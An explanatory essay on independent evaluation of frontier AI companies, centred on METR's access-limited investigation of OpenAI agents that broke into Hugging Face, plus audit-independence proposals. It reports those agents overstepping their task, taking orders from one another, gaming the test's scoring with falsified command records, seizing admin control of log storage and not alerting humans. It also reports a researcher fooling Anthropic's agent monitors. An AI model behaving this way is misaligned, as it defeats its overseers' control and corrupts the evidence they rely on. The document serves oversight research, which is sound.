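Companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, largely decide for themselves which outside evaluators may examine a model before its release. These evaluators test, for example, whether the model would help someone build a weapon or would deceive its users. Like the academics who studied Facebook's feed in 2020, they see only what the company allows, and the company reviews what they write.

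### Getting access before release

Without an agreement, an evaluator has to wait until a model is on sale and test it as any customer could. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products. Several leading companies have given some evaluators earlier access, but Apollo Research (2026), which does this kind of testing, notes that they did so voluntarily.

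Companies usually negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator and rarely make the terms public. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, companies can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The few terms that evaluators have disclosed are similar. The two sides agree on the subject and a fixed period, and the company can remove confidential information from the report.

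One example is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Between 16 February and 16 March, METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would escape their developers' control. In *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the newsletter secureainow praises the project because the companies had no right to approve the final report. But the report opens with a statement about redactions, so the companies could evidently remove some material.

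Evaluators working inside a company can run tests that would be impossible using only its public products. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that watches the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have raised the alarm almost immediately, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same.

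Evaluators depend on companies for computing power as well as permission. METR says on its website that companies it has worked with have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for a model's use.

### A study of ChatGPT in two parts

A company and its outside partners can also divide the work. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied people's emotional use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's staff used software to search millions of real conversations for signs of emotional attachment, so they didn't have to read the conversations themselves. They also surveyed more than 4,000 users. MIT's researchers ran a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, randomly assigning them to use ChatGPT by text or voice and to discuss different kinds of subjects.

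In the trial, people who used ChatGPT more also tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers had randomised how people used ChatGPT, not how much, so loneliness may have led people to use it more. Outsiders could not repeat the analysis in OpenAI's half of the research because the conversations were private.

This division lets readers see who produced each result, but MIT's half was not fully independent because researchers from both organisations co-wrote both papers.

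### The terms of METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who was under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

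They had seven questions to answer about the period from 26 June to 13 July, which OpenAI chose. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigating such incidents. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work.

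Because of the choice of questions, the public learned more about flaws in the test than about possible flaws in the agents' training. METR found that the test had probably contributed to the agents' behavior, because many of its tasks were impossible, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. But a researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another. The investigators could not pursue this because training was out of scope.

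The investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not, for example, test whether the model still misbehaved when given different instructions. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request data, though OpenAI granted several requests and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth.

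METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, which gave it broad power because almost all the evidence came from internal records. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

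METR secured two protections: the right to describe the main terms of the engagement, and the right to state at the front of the report whether OpenAI had made any important redactions that weren't clear from the text. METR wrote that OpenAI had not. Such a statement can't replace the missing details, but readers can learn from it whether the investigators think the gaps matter.

### What the investigators established

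METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

The investigators also tested whether OpenAI had given them enough data. They had messages the agents sent one another and transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. At first they had only about 80 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected, and later about 285. They drew 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack. They could trace only three of these to an agent whose transcript they had, though OpenAI later traced six.

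OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators already had some of these. METR estimated that the final set covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

This was a useful check on completeness, like comparing an API's data with records from users' browsers, but OpenAI supplied both sets of records. The comparison revealed an incomplete selection, which may have been innocent. It might not have revealed missing agents if a company had removed them from both sets.

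The agents could also have tampered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found false records of commands, which agents had created while testing ways to deceive the test's scoring system. These falsifications were small and easy to spot. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message records in any important way, but could not rule it out, because some agents had gained administrator control of the system that stored the records before OpenAI copied them. Auditors of a social media feed may be misled by the company, but they don't usually have to consider whether the ranking model itself has tampered with the evidence.

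### METR's view of the limits

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents under investigation had run on the same model.

These analysis agents made mistakes that took some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One of those agents submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR didn't catch the analysis agents lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

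METR presented its answers as preliminary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thought a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's remedies would address them. It acknowledged that this might take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation, like the one at OpenAI, could establish basic facts sooner.

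METR also disclosed that it depends on good working relationships with AI developers, and that its investigators worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It said these concerns affected their judgment calls about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. The admission is good evidence that fear of losing access can influence even an evaluator that takes no fee, but it doesn't show which sentences would have been different.

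Commenters on the online forum LessWrong disagreed about how to describe the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. One argued that the report was not independent in any sense, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite METR again. This commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their data proved inadequate. A third thought the report was limited but much better than having only the company's own account.

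The first reader was right that OpenAI controlled access and redaction, but wrong to deny that the investigators had any independence. Wagner's phrase for the Facebook academics, "independence by permission", describes their position well. They requested better data, reported findings that embarrassed OpenAI and published the terms that readers used to criticise them.

### Evaluators who stay

By September 2026, AI companies were planning to host outside evaluators for much longer. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would provide "embedded evaluators" with access similar to an employee's. They would be able to watch a model develop in training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. They would also check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments.

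An embedded evaluator could learn things a brief visitor would miss. METR's investigators did not discover how incomplete their transcripts were until their second visit. Someone who had worked at OpenAI for months might have known which records existed and whom to ask. Embedding could also reduce the problem Wagner saw at Meta, where academics didn't request some data because they didn't know the company had it.

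But someone who works beside the same engineers for a year may come to share their assumptions, or hesitate to embarrass them. Accountants call this a familiarity threat, and it can arise even if the evaluator has no financial interest in the company's success. Goyal and colleagues describe a spectrum with a few embedded evaluators who have deep access at one end, and a larger group of auditors with less access but more independence at the other.

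Accenture also has a commercial interest in Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. A damaging report about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. A pooled fund would resemble the one that paid auditors in Gujarat if companies also gave up choosing their evaluators.

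Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators without commercial ties for being close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long been concerned about dangers from AI. An evaluator with such ties might exaggerate a danger, and one with a commercial stake might play it down. Readers need to know about both kinds of ties, though neither shows that a particular finding is wrong.

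The table compares METR's investigation with Anthropic's plan, using the five questions about control.

| | METR at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the question | Both, by agreement, for dates set by OpenAI | Broad areas announced, details still open |
| Holds the data | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Runs the analysis | METR, using OpenAI's models | Accenture |
| Pays | METR took no fee, but OpenAI supplied free computing | Anthropic pays Accenture |
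| Controls publication | METR wrote the report, but OpenAI could redact it | No standard yet |

The issue in the last row may be the hardest to settle. Anthropic said embedded evaluators could report incidents and inform the public about risks. But Anthropic and OpenAI have sought control over publication, according to Reuters, and this could limit what evaluators tell the public.

Better access also doesn't guarantee better tests. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a similar distinction. An evaluator could attend every meeting and still have no reliable way to tell whether a model would behave differently after release.

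### Safeguards for AI auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper published in January 2026, proposes audits of whole companies, including their security, their decision-making and the models they use only internally. Several of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI, so they have a professional interest in the demand for such audits.

Some of the proposed safeguards address auditors' conflicts of interest, including the financial disclosures, cooling-off periods and standard terms mentioned earlier. Without a cooling-off period, an auditor hoping to work at Anthropic soon after an audit would have a reason to go easy on the company. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on payments from the companies they audit.

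Other safeguards would let auditors choose their own measures and widen the audit if they found something unexpected. At OpenAI, such a rule might have let METR examine whether training had taught the agents to take orders from one another. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. If trade secrets had to stay out of the public report, the company's board and sometimes a regulator could read the full version.

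A separate organisation, modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States, would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. This safeguard is especially useful against familiarity, because back-checks like those in Gujarat might reveal that an evaluator has become too friendly with the staff, and disclosing a payment won't.

The paper also proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is the best current practice. At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are impossible for now, according to the paper, for technical and organisational reasons. The levels are a sensible warning that an evaluator with an employee's badge has not necessarily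 seen everything.

The case for these safeguards is based mainly on experience in other industries. Disclosure and cooling-off periods would probably help, but neither would give evaluators the right to enter a company without its consent.

### Grading independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* proposes replacing the label "independent" with three grades, each from 0 to 3. The first depends on who controls the auditor, and the third on who could have altered the evidence without detection. The paper was written for audits of AI agents, including audits done by another AI.

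| Grade | Who controls the auditor | How far the evidence can be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited team reviews itself | It is the AI agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team under the same management | The agent couldn't have altered it, but the company could |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | Nobody could have altered it after it was recorded and locked |
| 3 | An organisation someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | Nobody could have fabricated it beforehand either |

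The second grade measures how much technology the auditor and the audited system share. If both use the same AI model, they may overlook the same faults. Suppose each misses a fraction p of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete overlap. Then

chance that both miss a fault = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two checks each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of faults will get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% will get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 20% will get past both and the second check will add nothing.

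Adding more checkers of the same kind doesn't help much. The paper calculates that n equally correlated checkers are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten are worth about 1.8, and no number of them can be worth more than two. The paper also estimates that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle find. That figure comes from a model with assumed values, including a very high rate of shared mistakes, so it illustrates the problem without measuring it.

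An audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three:

overall grade = min(control, technology, evidence)

The lowest score sets the overall grade because an auditor's freedom from the company can't make up for fabricated records. By a rough reading of the scales, METR's investigation would earn at least a 2 for control. It would score badly on technology because one of OpenAI's own models did most of the reading. It could earn no more than a 1 for evidence because OpenAI held the logs. Its overall grade would therefore be 0 or 1, close to that of a company reviewing itself.

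This seems too harsh a summary of an investigation that found gaps in the company's data and got most of them filled. The three separate grades are more useful because they suggest specific improvements. METR could have repeated part of the analysis with another developer's model, if OpenAI allowed it. The paper also gives the top technology grade to any check that a person repeats by hand, so the investigators could have raised the grade of their most important findings by checking each one by hand.

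Even a grade of 3 for evidence would not show that the records were complete. Under the paper's proposal, auditors would therefore state separately what population each important record came from, whether collection finished, and what it left out. METR's first 285 transcripts could all have been genuine and still have omitted about 70% of the relevant activity.
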